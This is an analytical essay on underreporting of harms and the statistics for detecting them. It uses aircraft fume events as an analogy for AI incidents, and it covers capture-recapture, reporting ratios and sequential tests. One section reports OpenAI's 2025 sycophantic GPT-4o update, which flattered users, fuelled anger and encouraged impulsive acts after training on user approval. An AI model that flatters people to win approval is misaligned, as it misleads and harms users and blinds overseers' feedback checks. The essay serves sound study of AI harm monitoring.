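The company also expects fewer leaks. According to Lutton, the oil protects parts better against wear and leaves less coke, a hard deposit that can make seals fail. Eastman illustrates the claim about wear in a 2025 brochure with a chart that compares a new anti-wear additive with TCP. The oil may therefore also have become more or less toxic.

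Both sides could be right about the effect on reports. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 leaks a year and crews notice and report 60% of them, or 600. The new oil then cuts the leaks to 800 and the share that crews notice and report to 15%, which leaves 120 reports. Reports have fallen by 80% but leaks by only 20%, so an airline that looked only at reports would think the oil four times as effective as it was. To find the true figure, the airline would have to count leaks in a way that doesn't depend on smell, such as by swabbing the air ducts.

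Engineers also depend on the smell. Lutton notes that they sometimes can't find the stray drops and record "no fault found", but then the smell returns a few flights later. The new oil would weaken that second warning.

ETO 2330 is too new for airliner data to have settled the question. The US Air Force has approved it for military use, and in 2025 Eastman expected the first approvals for civilian aircraft no earlier than 2026.

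### Training a chatbot on users' approval

A chatbot's developer can similarly lose complaints as a warning sign by training the model to please the people who would otherwise complain. OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

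In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

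OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the model did well on general tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users over the experts and later called this the wrong decision.

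The trial was almost certain to produce a positive result, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval and then used approval to judge whether the training had worked. A user whom the chatbot had wrongly reassured might well click thumbs-up, so the harm would count in the update's favour. The comparison with low-odour oil is imperfect, because the oil would at worst hide an existing leak, while OpenAI's training also made the model behave worse.

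User feedback did help, however. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The flattery was blatant enough for people to notice within days. A subtler change that made users slightly more dependent over a year would have been much harder to catch this way.

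OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it may not help with dependence, since a dependent user can remain satisfied for years. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, and these tests don't rely on users to complain.

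### Few AI harms complete the chain

Chatbot users are more like airline passengers than crew members. According to *Underreporting Fume Events*, passengers who feel unwell after a flight seldom connect it with the cabin air. Users who sleep badly after a long conversation with a chatbot probably seldom connect the two either. Someone who follows slightly wrong advice about a tax form may never learn that it was wrong, and people may lose a skill too gradually to notice.

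Even users who suspect the chatbot have no obvious place to report it. A thumbs-down applies to a single reply, but no single reply causes dependence that builds up over months. Users can complain to the company, but it may not pass the complaint on to anyone else.

In the sleeplessness example, the imaginary chatbot gives 10,000 people a week a bad night, and all of them notice that they slept badly. Suppose that 1% blame the chatbot, 10% of those know where to report it, half of those file a complaint, and the company passes on one complaint in five. The regulator would then receive one report a week.

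Journalists make up for some of this underreporting. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the database's 962 incidents as of March 2025 and warns that they are neither a complete nor a representative set of AI harms. Journalists favour surprising and controversial events, and volunteers submit only a very small fraction of those to the database, almost always from articles in English. Harms that nobody has yet clearly described are likely to be missing.

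The database's contents reflect this selection. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in one group of incidents and 44 scams, nearly all involving deepfakes, in another. Crashes and scams have a date and a victim, which makes them easy to report as news. Contributors' personal interests matter too. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire. The researchers suspect that this partly reflects who submitted articles, since a small team of the database's editors submitted many of them.

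In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) ask how to record a harm that spreads across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. The database accepts such harms, but its editors find them the hardest to analyse and compare. If a newspaper investigated the sleepless users, the editors might create a single entry for all of them.

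Developers could supply information that journalists can't, but they rarely do. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged some articles as containing a company's official response to an incident. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these weren't official responses. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and others not responsible for the system.

### When publicity raises the count

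Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, lawsuits or new rules rather than by an increase in harm. It can happen even when most real cases go unreported.

In the sleeplessness example, another million people sleep badly each week for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If they are as likely as the real victims to blame it, they will send the regulator 100 reports a week alongside the one genuine report. If a newspaper story about chatbots and sleep then raises the share of people who blame the chatbot from 1% to 10%, the regulator will receive about 1,010 reports a week instead of 101, even though the chatbot is no more harmful than before. Only ten of those reports will be genuine.

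Some of the growth in the AI Incident Database is probably due to stimulated reporting. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the number of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had already passed that of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, but that all the world's media coverage still captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. The share of cases that reach the news can grow and still be tiny. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those in a category that includes chatbot-induced delusions rose. The harms themselves may have changed, or journalists may have turned to a newer topic.

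Reports of fumes on the Boeing 757 are just as ambiguous. Winder and Michaelis found 16 in the British regulator's records for 1988 to 1998 and 88 for 1999 to January 2004, a rise from between one and two a year to about 17. British pilots had new reasons to report, because the Australian Senate held its inquiry into cabin air in 1999 and 2000 and BALPA surveyed its members in 2001. But the air may also have got worse. One pilot wrote in the survey that most of their 20 or more events had occurred in the past year, and the airline later took steps to phase out an engine model that seemed especially troublesome.

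The German insurer's 524 reports could be inflated for similar reasons. Fume events received intense media attention in Germany in the late 2010s. Since 2017 the insurer has also asked crew members who feel ill after a fume event to see a doctor promptly, and it pays for the examination. The insurer's total may therefore include many unrelated illnesses, even if the aviation authority's count of 66 is far too low.

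Regulators sometimes want to encourage reporting. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, cites a European recommendation that airlines train pilots, cabin crew and maintenance workers at least once a year to recognise and document fumes. If airlines did this, reports should rise even if the air stayed the same. An analyst would need to know when each airline began the training to avoid mistaking an increase in reports for an increase in illness.

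The dates of the events also help show whether publicity explains a rise in reports. If it does, many of the new reports should describe events that happened before the publicity began.

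## Turning reports into rates

The number of reports that a monitoring system receives is the product of three factors:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 1,000 does harm, and 2% of the harmed users get a report through to the regulator. The regulator receives 200 reports that year and 400 the next. People may have held twice as many conversations, the chatbot may have become twice as dangerous, or users may have become twice as likely to complain. All three could also have grown by about 26%, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. The regulator would want to respond differently in each case, but it can't tell from the count alone which one happened.

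Dividing reports by the number of conversations adjusts for how much the system is used, but the result is still the rate of harm per conversation multiplied by the reporting rate. An analyst who doesn't know the reporting rate can still recover the trend in harm if that rate stays the same, because it cancels out when one year's figure is divided by another's. But if the reporting rate rises from 2% to 3% while harm stays the same, harm will appear to have grown by half. The analyst therefore needs either a good reason to think the reporting rate was stable or a way to measure it.

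Australia's two official lists of fumes and smoke on aircraft show how an unstable rate can mislead. Crews and airlines report incidents to the transport safety bureau, the ATSB, and defects to the regulator, CASA. The ATSB's *An analysis of fumes and smoke events in Australian aviation* (2014) compares the two lists for 2008 to 2012. Reports to the ATSB rose every year, which it attributed at least partly to better reporting, while reports to CASA peaked in 2010 and then fell slightly. The BAe 146 had the highest rate per hour flown of any aircraft type, and over three-quarters of its defect reports concerned oil in the cabin air. Yet the ATSB received only five reports about it in five years, so anyone relying on the ATSB's list alone would have missed the type with the highest rate.

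Analysts also have to choose a unit of exposure. If oil leaks in a burst when engine power changes, a rate per departure makes sense, because every flight has one take-off however long it lasts. A slow background leak is better measured per hour. With chatbots, if people start holding twice as many conversations each, harm per user can double while harm per conversation stays the same.

### How often fume events happen

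Published rates of fume events range from 2.7 to about 800 per million flights. The lowest come from the FAA. *Aircraft Cabin Bleed Air Contaminants* (Day, 2015) took the agency's range of 2.7 to 33 from two older studies. The FAA's website now gives only "less than 33". *Smoke, Odors, and Fumes Events in US Airliners* (DeJohn, Alves and colleagues, 2023) gives a new count, made for the agency from service difficulty reports, which airlines must file when smoke, vapour or noxious odours enter the cabin.

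The Wall Street Journal used the same reports but got a much higher figure for recent years. Its reporters collected more than a million records covering 15 years, according to *Toxic Fumes Are Leaking Into Airplanes*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the investigation. They trained a statistical model on reports that experts had already classified, used it to pick out likely fume events, and then had a large language model check the results.

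The highest figures come from records that outsiders can't inspect. Jalopnik's *Toxic Fume Leaks On Planes Making Both Passengers And Crew Horribly Sick* attributes the figure of 800 to internal data from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. The flight attendants' union AFA reached a similar figure for one airline by combining reports from crew, insurers, doctors and the US workplace safety agency. The National Academies cited the union's figure but couldn't establish how common such incidents were in general, because the airlines treated much of their data as proprietary. *Health Effects of Contaminants in Aircraft Cabin Air* (Bagshaw, 2013) gives both a count of reports and an estimate of events for Britain.

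| Source | Period | What it counts | Events per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, for the FAA | Studies published in 2008 and 2012 | Contaminated air events in the US | 2.7–33 |
| DeJohn and colleagues | 2016–2019 | Reports that definitely or possibly involve oil, hydraulic fluid or fuel, all US airlines | 17.5–30.4 |
| Wall Street Journal, via Online Journalism Awards | 2014 | Reports classified as fume events, largest US airlines | 12 |
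| Wall Street Journal, via Online Journalism Awards | 2024 | The same | 108 |
| Airline association, via Jalopnik | Not given | Internal industry data | About 800 |
| AFA, via National Academies | 1997 or earlier | Air quality incidents at one airline | 760 |
| UK regulator, via Bagshaw | 2007 | 116 reports of fume events in 1.3 million flights | 89 |
| Committee on Toxicity, via Bagshaw | 2007 | Estimated air quality events (1 in 2,000 flights) | 500 |

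Definitions account for much of the spread. DeJohn and colleagues found 6,656 reports of smoke, odours or fumes. They classed 660 of these as definite cases of contamination by oil, hydraulic fluid or fuel, and another 487 as possible cases because of the repairs that followed. Counting all 6,656 would have raised their rate from 17.5 per million to about 176. According to FlightGlobal, at least one crew member or researcher reported fumes or a smell on 38 of the 100 flights that Cranfield University sampled. Treating each of those flights as an event would give an implausible rate of 380,000 per million flights, although none of the 100 counted as having a fume event.

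The figures also describe different periods. The Journal's rate for 2014 is well within the FAA's range, so the two don't conflict for the early years. The FAA's website gives an old figure.

The two British figures differ because one counts reports and the other estimates events. One event per 2,000 flights would mean 650 events in 1.3 million flights, and 116 reports would be 18% of them. Similarly, the Journal's 108 reports per million would be about 14% of the airline association's 800 events. Both percentages are plausible reporting rates, but they are valid only if each pair of figures covers the same kind of event, which is doubtful. The Committee on Toxicity's *Annual Report 2007* mentions incident data from three airlines, so the British estimate may not hold for others.

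The choice of figure also determines how many flights researchers must sample to expect one event. Day calculates about 30,000 flights at a rate of 33 per million, but at 800 per million the number is only 1,250.

### The ninefold rise in the Journal's figures

The Journal's rate rose from 12 to 108 per million departures in ten years. Growth in air traffic can't explain this, because the rate is per departure. Fume events became more common, airlines reported more of them, or both.

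A change in reporting protocols came too late to explain much of the rise in reported fume events, although the FAA told the Journal that the change was partly responsible, according to TravelPulse's *Toxic Fumes Are Leaking Into Airline Cabins More Often*. The FAA issued the new guidance, *Voluntary Reporting of Fume or Smoke Events Onboard Passenger-Carrying Aircraft*, on 12 November 2024, so it could affect only the last 50 days of the Journal's ten-year period. For the guidance to account for even half of the 2024 figure, airlines would have had to report fume events at more than eight times their previous rate during those 50 days, and at about 60 times that rate to account for the whole rise.

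The guidance isn't binding either, and it mainly concerns the content of reports. The FAA wants airlines to record details such as the smell, its source, how long it lasted and whether anyone needed medical attention. Fuller descriptions might have helped the Journal's software recognise more reports as fume events, but again only for seven weeks. In their *Letter to FAA on Toxic Fume Events* (Office of Rep. Pappas, 2025), members of Congress accept that the guidance may have contributed to the latest rise but point out that reports had been increasing for a decade.

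Reporting could still have improved for other reasons over those ten years. Crews heard more about fumes from unions, lawmakers and the press, and the Journal had no independent measure of the share of events they reported. Differences in reporting are less likely to explain the gap the Journal found between aircraft types. At the three largest US airlines that fly both types, the rate for the Airbus A320 family was more than seven times that for the Boeing 737. Crews at the same airline use the same forms and have the same managers, so they should report similar shares of events. A320 crews may be more alert to fumes because of the aircraft's reputation, but that would explain the whole gap only if they reported seven times as large a share of events.

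The Journal also found that repeat incidents became far more common after Airbus loosened its maintenance requirements. So part of the rise is probably real, but the data can't show how much.

### Estimating chatbot failures without reports

For AI, the reporting rate is usually unknown and probably tiny. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure and harm separately, from whatever public sources they can find. They answer their four-part question for two periods in a row and grade the evidence behind each estimate in four tiers:

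1. An authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes, gives the figure directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or because their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The final answer gets the grade of its weakest estimate. The method then sorts each harm by two trends, in exposure and in harm per exposure:

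| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |

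If the analyst can't determine either trend, the harm can't be classified. This was the case for the paper's examples of cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and fail.

The main worked example is the earlier question of how often chatbots fail US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No source gives the number of failures, so the researchers estimated it from second-tier evidence. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale it up to all chatbots, and kept the 18% of users who are in the United States. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to estimate how many of these users had such a conversation each week. Finally, they applied the failure rates they had derived from OpenAI's tests, which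 stay at 60% until July 2025 and fall to 8% by October.

By this estimate, conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while failures rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Failures per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33, or to about 56% of the earlier rate. The paper prints this ratio as 3/1.7, but it should be 1.7/3. The researchers classify the harm as mitigating.

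News coverage would have suggested the opposite. The researchers also searched an OECD monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were duplicates or general accounts of how chatbots behave. The remaining entries described one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

The classification is only moderately certain. A simulation allowed for the harm estimates being wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Both factors are rough judgements. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to unclassifiable.

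### Testing the assumptions

The estimate rests on less evidence than its many steps suggest. Because the researchers used 0.15% for every week of both years, the estimated growth in conversations reflects only the growth in users. If distressed people became more willing to confide in chatbots, the true growth was faster. The estimated fall in failures per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, and its models may have failed less often in ordinary ones. OpenAI also published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% failure rate for early 2024 is a guess. If the average failure rate for 2024 was 33%, chatbots didn't improve between the two years.

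The researchers also applied OpenAI's results to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI's share of use had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If the other chatbots had kept failing in 60% of these conversations, the overall failure rate for 2025 would be 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.60, or about 0.44. Failures would total 5.3 million instead of 4 million, but the failure rate would still have fallen. The other chatbots would have had to fail in practically every such conversation to cancel out OpenAI's improvement. The assumption therefore affects the size of the decline much more than its direction.

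An average can still hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. Character AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers and designed to agree with them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or such platforms separately.

The paper concludes that total harm is still rising, but its own assumptions imply that the number of failures had fallen steeply by the end of 2025. Comparing whole years hides this encouraging decline. The table shows the calculation for three months, with the number of users for July 2025 interpolated.

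| Month | US weekly users | Relevant conversations per week | Failure rate | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | About 160 million | 240,000 | 60% | 144,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

In December 2025 there were slightly fewer failures per week than in January 2024, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. The yearly total for 2025 was higher only because of the months before August. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period. Shorter periods would solve this, but few sources publish monthly figures.

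### News counts compared with mandatory reports

News-based databases miss most incidents, but they could still show the trend if they missed a constant share. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers could therefore compare the AI Incident Database with a nearly complete official list of collisions.

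Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 0 would mean they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together. Late news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never raised it above 0.199 or made it statistically significant.

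The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", first from the news data and then from the state's data. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062. In 54% of months the news database had no incidents at all, although companies reported at least one collision every month. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, but the calendar gives 74.)

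Some of the mismatch comes from differences in definition. The news data included a few incidents outside California and some Teslas that a human was supervising. Journalists also have no reason to cover a collision that only scrapes a bumper. But a regulator with only the news data would have been wrong about when collisions rose and fell, and most AI regulators have no better data than news reports.

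Abraham and colleagues then divided the number of incidents reported in the news by the miles driven. The number of incidents was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the rate per mile seemed to decline. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than greater danger, accounts for the number of incidents. But the evidence for a decline is weak, because if the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would have appeared by chance about 27% of the time.

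News coverage was more useful for tracking exposure. The researchers used it to work out when the self-driving company Waymo began testing in California, when its rival Cruise joined it, and when Cruise withdrew after an incident in October 2023. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers instead counted the programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. This measures interest in the tools, which may have little to do with how many deepfakes people produce.

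### Estimating the cases on neither list

When no complete list exists, two incomplete ones can sometimes give an estimate of the total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a helpline records 200 people whom a chatbot has harmed, clinics record 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The helpline therefore reached 30 of the clinics' 150 patients, or 20%. If it also reached 20% of all victims, there are 1,000 victims in total. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap, here 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. The two lists contain 320 different people, so an estimated 680 victims are on neither.

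The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. This is often false. If clinics refer patients to the helpline, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If people who have called the helpline no longer see a need to visit a clinic, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

Differences in severity cause the same problem even when neither list influences the other. Suppose each list independently catches half of 200 severe cases and 5% of 800 mild ones. Each list then has 140 cases, 100 severe and 40 mild. The overlap should be about 50 severe cases and two mild ones. The formula gives 140 × 140 / 52, or about 377, when the true total is 1,000. The method misses mainly mild cases, so it is least reliable for diffuse harms.

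In the Australian lists of fumes and smoke events for 2008 to 2012, the ATSB had 1,263 reports and CASA had 1,010. The ATSB matched about half of its own reports, roughly 630, to CASA's to find the causes of the incidents. It didn't estimate a total, but the formula gives 1,263 × 1,010 / 630, or about 2,000 events. Together the lists contain about 1,640 different events, so about 400 would be missing from both.

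That estimate is unreliable, since some errors raise it and others lower it. Some airlines reported mostly to the ATSB and others mostly to CASA, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The lists also had different purposes. A smell from a passenger's bag might go to the ATSB, but it isn't an aircraft defect, so CASA wouldn't expect a report. A faulty smoke detector found during maintenance would normally go only to CASA. The formula counts such cases as failures to report. But an obvious event was probably more likely to reach both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The matching was also approximate. The ATSB paired reports about the same aircraft if their dates were within five days, and an aircraft with a recurring smell could easily have had two separate events in that time.

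## Finding a pattern in many weak reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug or what share of the reactions doctors reported, so they look for unknown side effects by comparing reports across products. If a complaint makes up a much larger share of the reports about one product than of those about others, the regulator has a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation. AI regulators may need the same approach, because companies' automated monitoring misses some harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that finding these harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

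### The two-by-two table

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 complaints about chatbots, and 500 of them concern a product called Chatbot A.

| | Sleeplessness | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 (a) | 460 (b) | 500 |
| All other chatbots | 190 (c) | 9,310 (d) | 9,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of Chatbot A's complaints that concern sleeplessness by the same share for all other chatbots:

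PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 8% ÷ 2% = 4

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (40/460) ÷ (190/9,310) = 4.3

The two ratios are close when the complaint is a small part of the total. Neither requires knowing the number of users. If Chatbot A had twice as many users, or if its users became twice as likely to complain about everything, both of its counts would double and the ratios would stay the same. Aviation regulators could use the same method. Oil predominated in Australia's defect reports on the BAe 146, and that would have stood out without any record of hours flown, provided oil made up a smaller share of the reports on other aircraft.

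In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested the PRR on British reports of drug reactions. For a signal, they required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and chance alone gives a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. Chatbot A's value is 76, well above the threshold.

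A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that Chatbot A makes sleeplessness four times as likely. Complaints don't show how many people used the product and slept well, so they can't be used to calculate a risk, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains for drugs. The PRR also depends on the number of complaints about other faults. If the developer fixed the faults behind half of the 460 other complaints, and nobody slept any worse, the PRR would still rise to 7.4.

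Publicity distorts the ratio when it encourages one kind of complaint more than others. Suppose Chatbot A had 470 complaints, ten of them about sleeplessness, for a PRR of about 1. Then a newspaper article about Chatbot A and sleep prompts 30 more complaints about sleeplessness, which gives the numbers in the table and a signal created entirely by stimulated reporting.

A dominant complaint can hide a signal in the same way. If an update made Chatbot A excessively flattering and 1,500 users complained about that, sleeplessness would account for only 40 of 2,000 complaints, and the PRR would fall to 1. A scandal about a rival company's chatbot disrupting sleep would also hide the signal, by raising the share of sleeplessness complaints in the bottom row.

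### Shrinking ratios based on few reports

Ratios based on a handful of reports are unreliable. Suppose one of the other chatbots has only five complaints, one of them about sleeplessness. Sleeplessness makes up 230 of the 10,000 complaints in the database, so the expected number among five is 5 × 230/10,000, or 0.115. One complaint is 8.7 times that number. But any chatbot with five complaints has about an 11% chance of getting at least one about sleeplessness, so a regulator watching 100 such chatbots would see a ratio at least this high for about 11 of them by chance.

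Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each ratio towards 1, the value for no effect, and it pulls hardest when the numbers are small. One simple version, which *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* applies to reports about a cancer drug, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number:

| | Observed | Expected | Ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot | 1 | 0.115 | 8.7 | 1.5/0.615 = 2.4 |
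| Chatbot A | 40 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 40.5/12 = 3.4 |

Chatbot A now ranks above the small chatbot. The drug study also calculates a 95% confidence interval and counts a signal only if the whole interval lies above the value for no effect. But a new product with few users may do harm for some time before it has enough reports to overcome the shrinkage.

### Checking the data every month

Regulators keep checking as new reports arrive, and every check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose nothing is wrong, and a regulator repeatedly applies a test with a 5% false alarm rate to all the data so far. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced checks, 19% after ten and 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

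A sequential likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the original version in the 1940s. Suppose that 2% of complaints about a chatbot normally concern sleeplessness, and the regulator would worry if the share were 4%. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each complaint:

- If the complaint concerns sleeplessness, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02, or 2.
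- If it concerns anything else, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

The score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the complaints if the share is 4% divided by their probability if it is 2%. The analyst raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

| End of month | Complaints so far | About sleeplessness | Expected at 2% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
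| 1 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 7 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 200 | 10 | 4 | 20.4 |

The alarm comes in the fourth month. An ordinary 5% test would have raised it in the third, since the chance of seven or more such complaints out of 150 is about 3%. The method used here takes a month longer because it guards against false alarms from repeated checks.

The protection works because the score behaves like a gambler's money. If the true share is 2%, each complaint is a fair bet, since 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The analyst can therefore check after every complaint, for as long as they like, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

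This open-ended test can be slow to detect a problem that starts when a product changes. Suppose the chatbot behaves normally for 1,000 complaints, 20 of them about sleeplessness, and the score falls to about 0.002. If an update then doubles the share of sleeplessness complaints to 4%, it would take roughly 1,200 more complaints for the score to reach 20.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below its starting point. The score is usually a sum of logarithms, so the analyst adds 0.69 for each sleeplessness complaint, subtracts 0.02 for each of the others, and resets any negative total to zero. With the same alarm level, it would typically detect the update within about 400 complaints. But a CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer has to decide how often that is tolerable and set the alarm level to match.

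### Finding a group that suffers more than others

A harm may also be concentrated in one group of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a sequential test for this, which compares each group's share of complaints with its share of users. If women over 65 make up 5% of a bank's loan applicants but 10% of those who complain, they are overrepresented by a factor of two. The test flags a group once the evidence shows overrepresentation by more than a chosen factor, β.

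The method makes three main assumptions. First, the analyst knows the make-up of the user population, though not how many people the system harmed. Second, in the basic version, reports arrive independently of one another and the mix of reporters doesn't change over time. Third, no group is too much more likely than average to report a harm. If the test flags a group at β, and that group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the population as a whole, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

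Dai and colleagues' preferred version places bets that a group is overrepresented and adjusts the stakes as reports come in. Because it tests many groups at once, it requires stronger evidence to flag each one. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, a £1 stake has to grow to £290 before the test flags a group.

The researchers first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order VAERS, the US vaccine database, received them, and grouped people by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before the US regulator extended the vaccine to 12- to 15-year-olds. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

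The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Someone in early 2021 would have had to pick out myocarditis first, perhaps from doctors' published case reports. Even without a vaccine, young men also get myocarditis more often than most people, so their overrepresentation alone couldn't show that the vaccine was responsible.

The second test used records of 183,000 people who applied to three large US mortgage lenders in 2019. The harm was rejection despite healthy finances, as measured by the ratio of debt to income. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who complains. The table gives the average number of complaints the betting test needed before it flagged any of 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

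| β | Financially healthy applicants complain most | Every rejected applicant complains | Financially weak applicants complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

A slightly stricter threshold can require many times more complaints. In the right-hand column, less trustworthy complaints also triggered the alarm sooner. Even so, the first group the betting test flagged had, on average, between 1.65 and 1.98 times the typical risk of unfair rejection. A faster test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and financially weak applicants complaining most, it needed only 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average risk just 5% above normal.

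The method can't find a harm that affects every group equally. If Chatbot A disturbed every group's sleep to the same extent, no group would be overrepresented and the test would flag nothing. The method also requires demographic data on users, which AI companies rarely publish.

### A reporting system for a single AI product

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a broader system. People affected by a particular AI product would report bad experiences, an administrator would analyse the reports together as they arrived, and certain patterns would lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can fix the product but may ignore the results. An outside body may have to rely on publicity or the courts, and often runs out of money. Dai, Raji and colleagues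 know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases don't qualify because each covers many products.

Two US government databases show why it matters to analyze reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond to the customer. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from them. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that are reported unusually often, and have discovered several this way. The VAERS approach is more likely to reveal a diffuse harm.

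### Sorting complaints written in free text

Complaints must be sorted into categories before anyone can fill in the two-by-two table. VAERS reports already carry standard medical terms, but someone complaining about a chatbot might write "it kept me up again" or "my husband talks to it until four", and software would have to recognise both as sleep complaints.

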